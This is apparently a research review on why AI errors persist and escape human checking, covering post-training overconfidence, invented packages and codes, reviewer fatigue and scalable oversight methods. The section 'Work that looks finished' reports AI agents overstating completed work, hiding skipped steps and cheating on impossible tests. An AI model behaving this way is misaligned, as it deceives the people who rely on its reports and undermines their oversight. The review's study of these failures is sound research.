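Huang and colleagues' main finding concerns confidence. A model builds an answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. The researchers took the geometric mean of these probabilities. For an answer of three tokens, this is

p = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)^(1/3)

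An answer counted as near-certain if p was at least 0.95. This threshold is easier to meet than it sounds, because once a model has produced the first token of a name, the rest are often nearly certain. In a three-token name, if the second and third tokens have a probability of 1, the first needs only 0.86.

The study tested five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, always taking the most probable answer. A program compared the answers with the correct ones, including known alternative names. Two annotators reviewed 500 of the near-certain errors and confirmed that 98.6% were wrong.

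| | Near-certain errors, base | Near-certain errors, post-trained | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

Near-certain errors became 10 to 35 times as common. The models had become more confident in general, so near-certain correct answers also increased, but only about two- to fourfold. High confidence was therefore a much weaker sign that an answer was correct (last column).

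Near-certain errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, those with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia views a month, rather than for the most obscure ones. A model may know enough about these subjects to produce a plausible name but not enough to produce the right one.

### How much of the change came from training

A post-trained model normally receives questions in a chat format, while a base model continues a text. This difference could itself affect confidence, so Huang and colleagues also gave three post-trained models the questions as plain text. The models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many near-certain errors as their base versions.

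The researchers conclude that changes to the models account for most of the increase and the chat format for the rest. Their counts don't really support this. Llama 3 8B made 18 near-certain errors as a base model, 637 after post-training with the chat format, and 108 after post-training without it. Removing the format eliminated about 85% of the increase for Llama 3 8B, about two thirds for Qwen3 8B, and about half for Mistral 7B. Training still had a substantial effect without the format.

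The control was also imperfect. The base models' prompt told them to answer with only a name and gave two worked examples, such as George Orwell as the author of *1984*. The plain prompt for the post-trained models had neither. Without examples, a model may be less sure how to phrase its answer, so the comparison could understate the effect of training by an unknown amount.

To see which stage of post-training was responsible, Huang and colleagues followed Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers published the model at every stage. The base model made 63 near-certain errors. After training to imitate example answers, it made 258. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, came next and raised the number to 621. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks then raised it to 852.

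Human approval cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of near-certain errors also rose at stages that used no ratings. Even the preference stage does not always use human ratings. In a second series of models, based on Mistral 7B, near-certain errors rose from 186 in the base model to 655 after DPO, which used AI ratings from a collection called UltraFeedback.

Huang and colleagues have a theory of why DPO makes models overconfident. Let Δ measure how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. DPO minimises

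−ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and β is a constant. The pull towards a larger Δ is proportional to σ(−βΔ). This is 0.5 when βΔ is 0, about 0.05 when it is 3, and about 0.002 when it is 6. It gets weaker but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap even if the model knows nothing that would justify preferring one answer.

To test this, they trained a Mistral model repeatedly on the same 3,000 pairs. It began with 1,615 near-certain errors and had 1,630 after one pass, but 2,409 after eight, while its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. When they limited the gap, it had 1,559 after eight passes and was as accurate as before. This is good evidence that the unlimited pull does harm in prolonged training, but it explains less about ordinary training, because a single pass hardly changed anything.

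Another of their measurements helps separate missing knowledge from overconfidence. When Mistral was near-certain of a wrong answer, they checked where it ranked the first token of the right answer. The median rank was 6th for TriviaQA, so the right answer was often near the top, but 42nd for PopQA. On obscure subjects, then, the model mostly lacked the right answer, and post-training made it more confident in a wrong one. Missing knowledge, rather than post-training, seems to explain where these models go wrong.

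### Whether anyone would notice the difference

Readers don't see token probabilities, so a wrong name looks the same to them whether the model gave it a probability of 40% or 97%. This is therefore not the kind of persuasion effect that Wen and colleagues looked for. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the models' wording also became more assertive, and no readers judged the answers.

Software can read the probabilities, though, and some systems pass an answer to a person only if the model gives it a low probability. A system that sent every answer below 0.95 for review would have missed at most 1% of the base models' errors, but between 5% and 16% of the post-trained models'. Both the number and the share of missed errors would have grown with post-training. But the check would not have been very practical for the base models, because it would have sent about nine in ten of their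 answers for review, including most of the correct ones.

Asking the model again would not help much either. When Huang and colleagues had Mistral answer ten more times with some randomness, it repeated the same wrong name in 68% of cases. They tested only short answers from fairly small models, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models most people use.

### Errors that a lookup would expose

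If training removes the errors that checkers notice, errors that are very easy to check should be disappearing. Invented software packages are a good test of this. AI models sometimes write code that calls for packages that don't exist. Programmers install packages by name from public registries, so anyone can check in seconds whether one exists.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models the same prompts that Spracklen and colleagues had used on models from 2024. In nearly 200,000 Python and JavaScript responses, the models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names. Open models had averaged 21.7% in the earlier study, so the 4.8% rate of DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, is a large improvement. Commercial models improved little in roughly two years, since they had averaged 5.2% in the earlier study and the best of them already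 had a rate of 3.6%.

These errors survived even though they are easy to detect. That counts against the idea that training removes whatever errors checkers can notice, but it doesn't refute the idea. A rater comparing two programs may never try to install the packages, and outsiders don't know whether developers check package names during training.

A simple registry lookup can mistake real packages for invented ones. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper put the rates of invented names at 4.6% to 6.1%, but about a fifth of the supposed inventions were real, often because a package goes by one name in the registry and another in code. A lookup can also miss an invented name if someone has since registered it. Attackers can register names that models tend to invent and fill the packages with malicious code. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered about six months later, at least one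 of them with malware.

Medical codes are another case where checking is easy. SNOMED CT is a catalogue that gives each medical concept a numerical code, and the last digit is calculated from the others so a computer can spot a typo. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave three models 68 hospital discharge summaries with the relevant phrases marked and asked for the codes. Between 14% and 19% of the models' codes did not exist. According to the detailed results, nearly all of these broke the catalogue's formatting rules, usually because the last digit was wrong, but the paper's conclusion gives the share as about a third.

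How common a concept was in medical notes had almost no relation to how often the models invented a code for it (the correlation was −0.04, where 0 means no relation). The models invented codes slightly more often for more specific concepts, with a correlation of 0.09. Some of the worst results were for routine blood measurements such as MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell.

This result is compatible with a link between rarity and error, because a concept can be very common while its code hardly ever appears in the text a model learns from. Doctors write "MCV" in their notes, not its SNOMED code. The code is then an arbitrary fact of the kind that Kalai and Vempala describe, and the frequency to count is the code's, not the concept's. The result still shows that errors can be plentiful in familiar subjects.

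Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, and they used that system to help prepare the correct answers. This makes their accuracy comparisons unreliable, but it doesn't affect whether a code exists.

When the models instead had to choose from a list of five real codes, invented codes almost disappeared. Many of the choices were still wrong, and checking the last digit doesn't catch a real code for the wrong condition. In this case, a fix aimed at easily detected errors left almost only those that take medical knowledge to detect.

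Neither study compares rare facts that are easy to look up with equally rare facts that hardly anyone can confirm, a comparison that would settle the question.

### Questions about things that don't exist

Researchers studying rare facts can never be sure how much a model has read about a subject. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) avoid this problem by asking about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real names to create 62,411 plausible concepts, such as a "Battle for Wagner" and a disease called "levamisole dermatitis", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text. A model that explains what such a thing is, or when it happened, must be making it up.

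Among the six models that answered the full set of questions, the share of answers that went along with the invention ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B. Missing knowledge can't explain this difference, because all six models knew equally little. They must differ in what they do when they don't know, which depends at least partly on training. Newer models aren't necessarily better. When asked what invented terms meant, Google's Gemma 2 9B made up an answer 28% of the time, and the newer Gemma 3 12B did so 87% of the time.

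The six models also accepted invented concepts more often when asked what they meant (33% of the time on average) than when asked whether they existed (16%). Larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3 improved up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version did worse. When asked where an invented event or other named thing was located, it made up an answer 43% of the time, compared with 16% for the 14-billion version.

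Jung and Gonen argue that questions about invented concepts are a good substitute for questions about rare ones. They compared how often models declined to answer across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. The rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.76 with those for rare concepts, but only 0.32 with those for common ones. This suggests that models that make up answers about invented concepts also tend to do so about rare ones. But some of the models that declined most often on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B, also declined more questions about real and common things, so part of their good result comes from a general tendency to decline.

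The study tested only post-trained models, so it can't show whether they bluffed less as base models. Badhe and colleagues say that training on human feedback may teach a model to avoid obscure questions, where a wrong answer could be penalized, or to give generic answers that leave out the rare details. The wide range in Jung and Gonen's results suggests that different companies' methods have had quite different effects.

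### The newest models, with and without search

The most accurate models now get far fewer hard factual questions wrong than a year ago. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test in which models answer difficult questions about business-related fields from memory. It reports each model's accuracy, hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not get right) and overall index (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). We can use these figures to work out how many questions a model got wrong.

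| Most accurate model at the time | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (November 2025, tied with Grok 4) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (late 2026) | 68% | 22% | 69% |

The last two rows use results published by Artificial Analysis, which runs the test. Wrong answers fell by more than half, mainly because the models had learned more facts. When they lacked the answer, they still usually guessed, much as Kalai and colleagues would expect given that most tests reward guessing.

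Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall index with 54 points, against 46 for Fable 5.1. Gemini answered no more than 66% of questions correctly, so it can have got at most about 12% wrong. A model can therefore answer slightly fewer questions correctly and still make far fewer errors. But the hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to quality. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in one set of results from Artificial Analysis, at 1%, and must have declined almost every question it could not answer.

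These results are not broken down by rarity, but *Beyond Questions* (2026) separates obscure subjects from popular ones. DeepSeek V3.2 showed the usual pattern, with 37% of its statements correct for obscure subjects and 48% for popular ones. GPT-5.4 showed the reverse, with 69% correct for obscure subjects and 62% for popular ones. But it supplied only 34% of the known facts about the obscure subjects, compared with 47% for the popular ones. GPT-5.4 seems to have said less about subjects on which it had less information, so the gaps led to omissions more than to errors.

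Monperrus (2026) found similar restraint when he asked 29 models about his own life, a subject he can check better than anyone else. Several, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, invented nothing. The test covers only one person, and a published researcher is less obscure than most people, but models from a few years earlier would have invented plenty in response to the same question.

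Some facts that seem to be missing from a model may only be hard to retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes the facts a model has stored from those it can produce when asked. The strongest of 13 models had stored more than 95% of the facts tested, all of which came from Wikipedia. Failures to produce stored facts were concentrated among rare facts and questions that reversed the usual direction, such as asking who wrote a book when the training text mostly lists an author's books. Letting a model reason before answering can help. Better retrieval could therefore reduce errors about rare facts without any new knowledge, but Wikipedia covers only a small part of what people might ask.

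Searching the web helps in a different way, by making it less important what a model remembers. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores for three models of late 2025:

| | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the benefit of search. But the models differed by 46 points when answering from memory and by only 11 when using search, which suggests that search makes up for much of what a model doesn't know.

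Jung and Gonen noticed that search also helps commercial chatbots recognise invented concepts, because a search for them finds nothing. They expect it to help less with rare things that do exist, since a model may find a few pages and still get the subject wrong. In hospitals and national security, where errors can be especially harmful, privacy and safety rules may prevent a model from searching at all.

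## Do people catch fewer errors as models improve?

Even when a model makes fewer errors, the people who check its work may catch a smaller share of them. The remaining errors may be subtler, so that a careful reader misses them. They may be so rare that readers stop looking carefully. Or the work may be so long that nobody checks most of it.

Bowkis and colleagues predict that training for approval concentrates mistakes among the subtle errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Boredom and overload would lower the detection rate even if training had no effect on which errors survive. Rest and extra time help a tired reviewer, but not one who doesn't know enough to recognise the mistake.

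### Subtler errors

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from the smallest GPT-3 to GPT-4. The tasks were additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based on people's estimates of how many out of 100 people would fail it. A program sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and "avoidant" (giving no real answer).

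The researchers then asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge a selection of the answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The participants typically accepted 10% to 40% of the wrong answers as correct, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*.

The only questions on which people rarely accepted wrong answers were easy additions and anagrams across a wider range of difficulty. People could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more of the answers to hard ones.

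The anagrams show that an answer can be hard to find but easy to check. Few people could unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", but anyone can confirm that "acknowledgements" uses the same letters. Checking which city is the largest within 98 km of Altea, Spain, requires a map and a list of populations.

The study also found that early models often gave no usable answer, which a reader can see at once. Later models nearly always answered, and their wrong answers usually looked sensible. In nine pairs of models with the same pretraining, the versions with further training avoided far fewer questions overall and gave more wrong answers. Six of these pairs belong to the BLOOM family, whose further training used example tasks and no human ratings, so human approval can't be the only cause of this change.

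The term "avoidance" makes the early models sound more cautious than they were, because much of it was text that nobody could interpret as an answer. Such text is less useful than a clear "I don't know", but a reader is much less likely to act on it than on a plausible wrong answer.

The published curves plot people's mistakes against the difficulty of the question, not the age of the model, so they don't show that people caught fewer errors from newer models. Zhou and colleagues also left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning. In an accompanying document, they collected dozens of similar failures from 2024 models, including the early reasoning model o1-preview, but this collection doesn't measure how common such failures are.

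Newer models get far more questions right. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports nearly perfect scores on a multiple-choice test. The remaining errors clustered in questions that required reasoning about probabilities or concerned science that is still changing. On the hardest questions, models from different families gave the same wrong answers. A reader who compared two chatbots might therefore take their agreement as confirmation, but the study did not test whether readers noticed the errors.

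Models' tendency to answer when they don't know has changed less. Zhou and colleagues measured this with essentially the hallucination rate described earlier, which was still 69% for Claude Fable 5.1.

### Errors planted in an AI judge's scores

A more recent experiment measured how the size of an error affects people's chances of catching it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten of these qualities without help. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each.

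The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. After discarding unclear cases, they had 26 planted errors to analyse.

The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's accurate scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, which on a scale from 1 to 5 turn the best possible score into the worst or the reverse.

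Rarity probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers had altered 34 of the 120 scores. The experts' knowledge clearly mattered in at least one case. A biology video said that DNA is copied in the wrong phase of the cell cycle, and all 12 experts had accepted its explanation when they scored it alone. One expert commented that they didn't know enough to judge.

The experts seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI's, which protected them from the planted errors. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was accurate. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors, about 11 ratings out of 312, moved towards the false score. The experts had made up their minds before seeing the AI's scores, but people who review AI work often see it before forming their own judgment.

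Teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another. A single researcher decided the correct scores after reading the AI's comments. So some of the "missed" errors may have been scores an expert could reasonably defend. But these problems don't explain the rise from 29% to 55% as easily. If better models make smaller mistakes, we should expect people to catch a smaller share of them.

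### Rare errors

People who search for something rare miss it more often than people who search for something common. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a visual search task. As *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. For 1,000 searches, this gives:

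| | Target in half of the searches | Target in 1% of the searches |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 500 | 10 |
| Share missed | 7% | 30% |
| Number missed | 35 | 3 |

The share missed more than quadrupled, but the number missed fell by over 90%. If AI errors became rarer to the same extent, users would be much better off despite paying less attention.

A lower error rate guarantees fewer errors only if the amount of work does not grow. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

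The low-prevalence effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 as a single set. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work, where cancer is rare, than in the later session, where half of the cases had it. Both settings used the same cancers, so the difference was not due to some being subtler.

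The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, someone who regularly catches an AI's wrong dates may still overlook a kind of mistake the AI rarely makes.

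People are more likely to miss targets that are rare, partly because they respond too hastily. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that misses are easy to reduce by letting people correct their responses. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as hard to reduce in much of the later research.

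Adding reviewers can even increase the miss rate. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. Under majority voting, the miss rate rose as groups grew from one student to seven.

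The reason is that a majority vote amplifies whatever most people do. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of catching an error, independently of the others. The chance that at least two catch it is

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35%

If three checkers each have an independent 40% chance of catching an error, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A team that follows up every objection will catch more than twice as many errors as one that takes a majority vote, but it will have more false alarms.

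Checking also becomes less rewarding as errors become rarer. If each check takes five minutes and catches every error, a reviewer finds an error about every 50 minutes when one answer in ten is wrong, but only about every 83 hours when one in a thousand is wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that keeping supervisors vigilant requires higher pay as an AI becomes more accurate.

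All these search experiments used images, and reading an argument is a different task. A reader can follow the reasoning or look up a source, and may notice a contradiction without looking for one. The same tendency probably affects readers of AI output, but their miss rates may differ. A good test would be to plant the same errors in an AI's answers at different frequencies.

### What people say about their checking

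Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people might stop checking once AI is accurate enough. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 and found that most users were still checking. Of the 890 people who gave a relevant answer to a question about checking, 75% said they checked AI results at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. A quarter mentioned comparing the results with other sources.

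These figures probably overstate how much people check. Respondents described their own behaviour when asked whether, why and how they checked. Someone who had once searched for a suspicious claim could truthfully say "yes".

About 11% of respondents said they checked when a result looked suspicious, seemed absurd or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that such people may skip checking when an answer contains only errors that are difficult to detect. Someone who checks only when a result seems wrong can check often and still never examine a convincing mistake.

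Some respondents said they checked the AI's output at first but stopped as they came to trust it. We would expect this if people become less vigilant as AI becomes more accurate, but a single survey can't show whether such people are becoming more common.

Warnings may help a little. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of people who had been warned about possible errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who had not been warned. These percentages don't measure how many errors each person caught. Kelley and colleagues' respondents disliked general reminders that AI makes mistakes but welcomed advice to double-check the results.

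### Work that looks finished

An AI agent can work for hours and produce more than anyone will read, so the reviewer often relies on the agent's own account of what it did. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that, in his experience, the appearance of AI output was improving faster than its quality, especially on hard-to-check tasks. He calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking".

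Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. Claude wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. The final report described the leftover old code as a deliberate choice to keep the program compatible. When Greenblatt asked Claude whether it had carried out the conversion, it said it had not.

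On large tasks, the model tended to skip the trickier parts, especially where a reader couldn't easily tell whether it had finished them. This is very close to the claim that errors gather where people don't see them. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded this behaviour because grading was poor on hard-to-check tasks, but he has not tested this.

Many of these failures were easy to expose if he asked the model whether it had followed all the instructions. Its reply usually disclosed that it had skipped something, but it was hard to know that he needed to ask. Having another AI review the work helped, though the work sometimes misled the reviewer too.

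This is one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt acknowledges that he gives models unusually difficult tasks and lets them run unsupervised for a long time, which makes such failures more common. Other people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less. He doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging anything.

He also expected rapid improvement. He gave about a 70% chance that the specific behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. If he is right, developers will fix the failures they can see, and the ones that remain will be harder to find. The year ends in April 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

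Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports a similar case described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to examine and correct. It said all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. Someone reading only the report would have had little reason to doubt it, though a record of opened files would have shown the problem in seconds. OpenAI has also acknowledged that Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including, in one case, changing code that did not exist.

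Developers have measured related behaviour with impossible coding tasks. Greenblatt mentions a rate for Claude Mythos Preview, which this table adds to the two that Bowkis and colleagues cite:

| Model | What the test counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cheating, despite clear instructions not to | about 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attempts to cheat the tests | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | False reports of success | 29% |

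Only the figure for GPT-5.5 directly measures false claims of completion. Cheating rates can include cases where the model admitted to cheating. The tests also differed, so the table can't be used to rank the models. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model on nearly every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt was not fully convinced, partly because the model cheated on impossible tasks about as often as earlier models did.

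A model is much more likely to make false claims on impossible tasks than in ordinary work, because it has no honest way to succeed. Suppose one task in 50 is impossible, and a model falsely reports success on 29% of those and never on any others. A user would then see a false report about once in 170 tasks, which is rare enough for the low-prevalence effect to matter. Checking a long piece of work also takes far more than five minutes.

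Training on human approval may explain some of this, but models are also pushed to cut corners in other ways. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders favoured long answers because they looked thorough. Long answers are expensive, so developers then push models to be concise, and a model pushed too far may do less than the user asked. A director at the chip company AMD examined nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and called the tool "lazy". Anthropic then blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

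### When tired approval becomes training data

Inattentive reviewers miss errors, and their inattention could also affect the next model. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how this might happen. An agent asks its user to approve one step after another until the user stops reading closely. The developer treats these approvals as signs of success and trains the next version on them. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make it still harder for people to exercise judgement.

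This would be worse than the selection effect described earlier, in which detection rates stayed the same, because each round would lower detection rates for the next. Training would then correct fewer errors and might reward more disguised ones.

Nobody appears to have observed the whole loop. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential", and their paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, but they cite evidence for some of the steps. Users describe approval fatigue, and experienced programmers who supervise coding agents often assume that the agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users showed that users' approval can make a model worse, but those users may not have been tired.

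A second experiment by Epping and colleagues provides the best measurement of how inattentive people lead to a flawed model. In their contests, 290 people labelled images of blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. Where participants gave yes-or-no answers and 20% of the images used for feedback were also cancerous, the groups' combined labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Neural networks trained on those labels missed 24% of the cancerous cells in new images, so they picked up most of the people's tendency to miss cancerous cells.

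The researchers also prevented much of this by asking participants for probabilities and correcting the combined estimates using images with known answers. The labels then missed only about 9% of the cancerous cells, and the networks trained on them improved too. But the participants never saw the networks' output, so the experiment could not show whether a flawed model makes its next reviewers less careful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for this effect in real use by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of fatigue.

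## Can AI-assisted checking reach the errors people miss?

The evaluators who watched the robot hand could not tell that it was in front of the ball, but a second camera to one side would have made this obvious. Whether an error is hidden depends on who is checking and with what tools, which is the main reason to hope that AI can help. An AI system can read every line of a long document, run code and look up sources without getting bored. It can also improve along with the models it checks, while human raters stay much the same. If AI checkers point out errors that raters miss, training can remove those errors too.

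In the selection model described earlier, raters caught 10% of the hard errors, so 18 of the 20 survived a round of training. If the raters also used an AI checker that caught 60% of errors of every type, and its misses were unrelated to theirs, only about 7 hard errors would survive (20 × 0.9 × 0.4). But an AI checker that caught only what the raters would have caught anyway would leave all 18, however high its overall detection rate.

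### Critiques and debates

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge work they could not judge well unaided. One of the simplest is to have a model write a critique, an account of what is wrong with an output. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws. The critiques even helped with summaries that other people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their summaries were also harder to critique. These models also seemed able to detect some flaws that they left out of their critiques.

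McAleese and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) used RLHF to train a critic that reviews code. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. Raters then compared the critic's reviews of this code, and training shifted the critic towards the reviews they preferred. On code that contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred the critic's reviews to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, which is direct evidence that AI can find errors people miss. But it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones.

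Irving and colleagues proposed another method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. Each debater has an incentive to find the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge may have to assess only that step.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions from QuALITY, which Wen and colleagues also used. Two models that could read the passage argued for different answers. The judges could not read it, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and AI judges 76%, compared with 48%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' study, a single model argued unopposed and its more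 persuasive arguments misled people, so having someone argue the other side may matter a great deal.

Khan and colleagues' debaters had information that the judges lacked. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with AI judges. Debate improved on the judge's own answers when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information. Debate therefore seems to be a good way to pass on facts. There is less evidence that it helps a judge who can read a whole argument but cannot assess it, which is the difficulty with many hard-to-check tasks.

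How an AI system presents its help also matters. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind had people verify facts in AI answers. Using the AI's verdict where it was confident and people's verdicts elsewhere worked better than relying on either alone. An AI assistant also made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict and explanation. Someone who simply accepts the AI's verdict can't catch the errors it misses. People trusted the assistant more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

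### Flaws that both people and models miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared how well people and AI models caught the same flaws in reasoning. They took an AI model's judgements of moral situations, each with an image and a chain of reasoning. They left some chains sound and planted a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail in the others. Each of 800 participants saw one chain and said whether it contained an error, and six models also checked the chains. The table shows the share of each type of flaw that the people and the models caught.

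| | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39% | 30% to 68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70% to 94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50% to 88% |

The best models caught more errors than people did, but both had the most trouble with missing steps. Noticing a missing step requires some idea of what should have been there, whereas a contradiction is visible on the page. Some readers may also have noticed the gap and thought the step too obvious to need stating. Repeating the check didn't help much, since five attempts at each chain caught the missing step at least once in only 42% of cases.

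Changing the instructions helped far more. A general question about errors exposed 31% of the missing steps, while a prompt that listed the possible kinds of error exposed 79%. Both produced false alarms on 20% of the sound chains. Asking specifically about missing steps increased detection to 90%, but it also increased false alarms to 50%. If 20 of 100 chains lacked a step, using the specific question instead of the list would catch about two more errors and add 24 false alarms.

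Much of the models' weakness therefore came from the question they were asked, not from a lack of ability. This is encouraging, but someone has to know which kind of error to ask about. Moral judgements are also an unusual test, because readers can disagree about which steps an argument needs.

### Errors planted in research papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and collected reviews from eleven AI systems. Different settings of the same model count as separate systems. Two of the eleven were commercial reviewing services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. The table shows five of the systems and the total for all eleven.

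| System | Planted errors caught | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |
| All eleven together | 93 | 3,641 |

Combining different systems helps. Together, the eleven systems caught 22 errors that the best one missed, while running the same model three times found nothing extra. But the systems also tended to miss the same errors. Seven of the 100 errors got past all eleven, though each would have had only about a 1 in 6,500 chance of doing so if the systems' misses had been unrelated.

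All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details and the assurance that the paper reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only those that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing information, but none of the systems flagged it. A checklist of what such papers should report might have helped, as the list of error types did in Park and colleagues' experiment.

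The hardest errors were omissions partly because of how the test was designed. The models easily found Litvak's first set of errors, and deleting text was one of the main ways of making the test harder. Nobody knows how common such omissions are among the errors in real papers. Litvak also used an AI model to match comments to errors and checked only some of the matches, so small differences between systems mean little.

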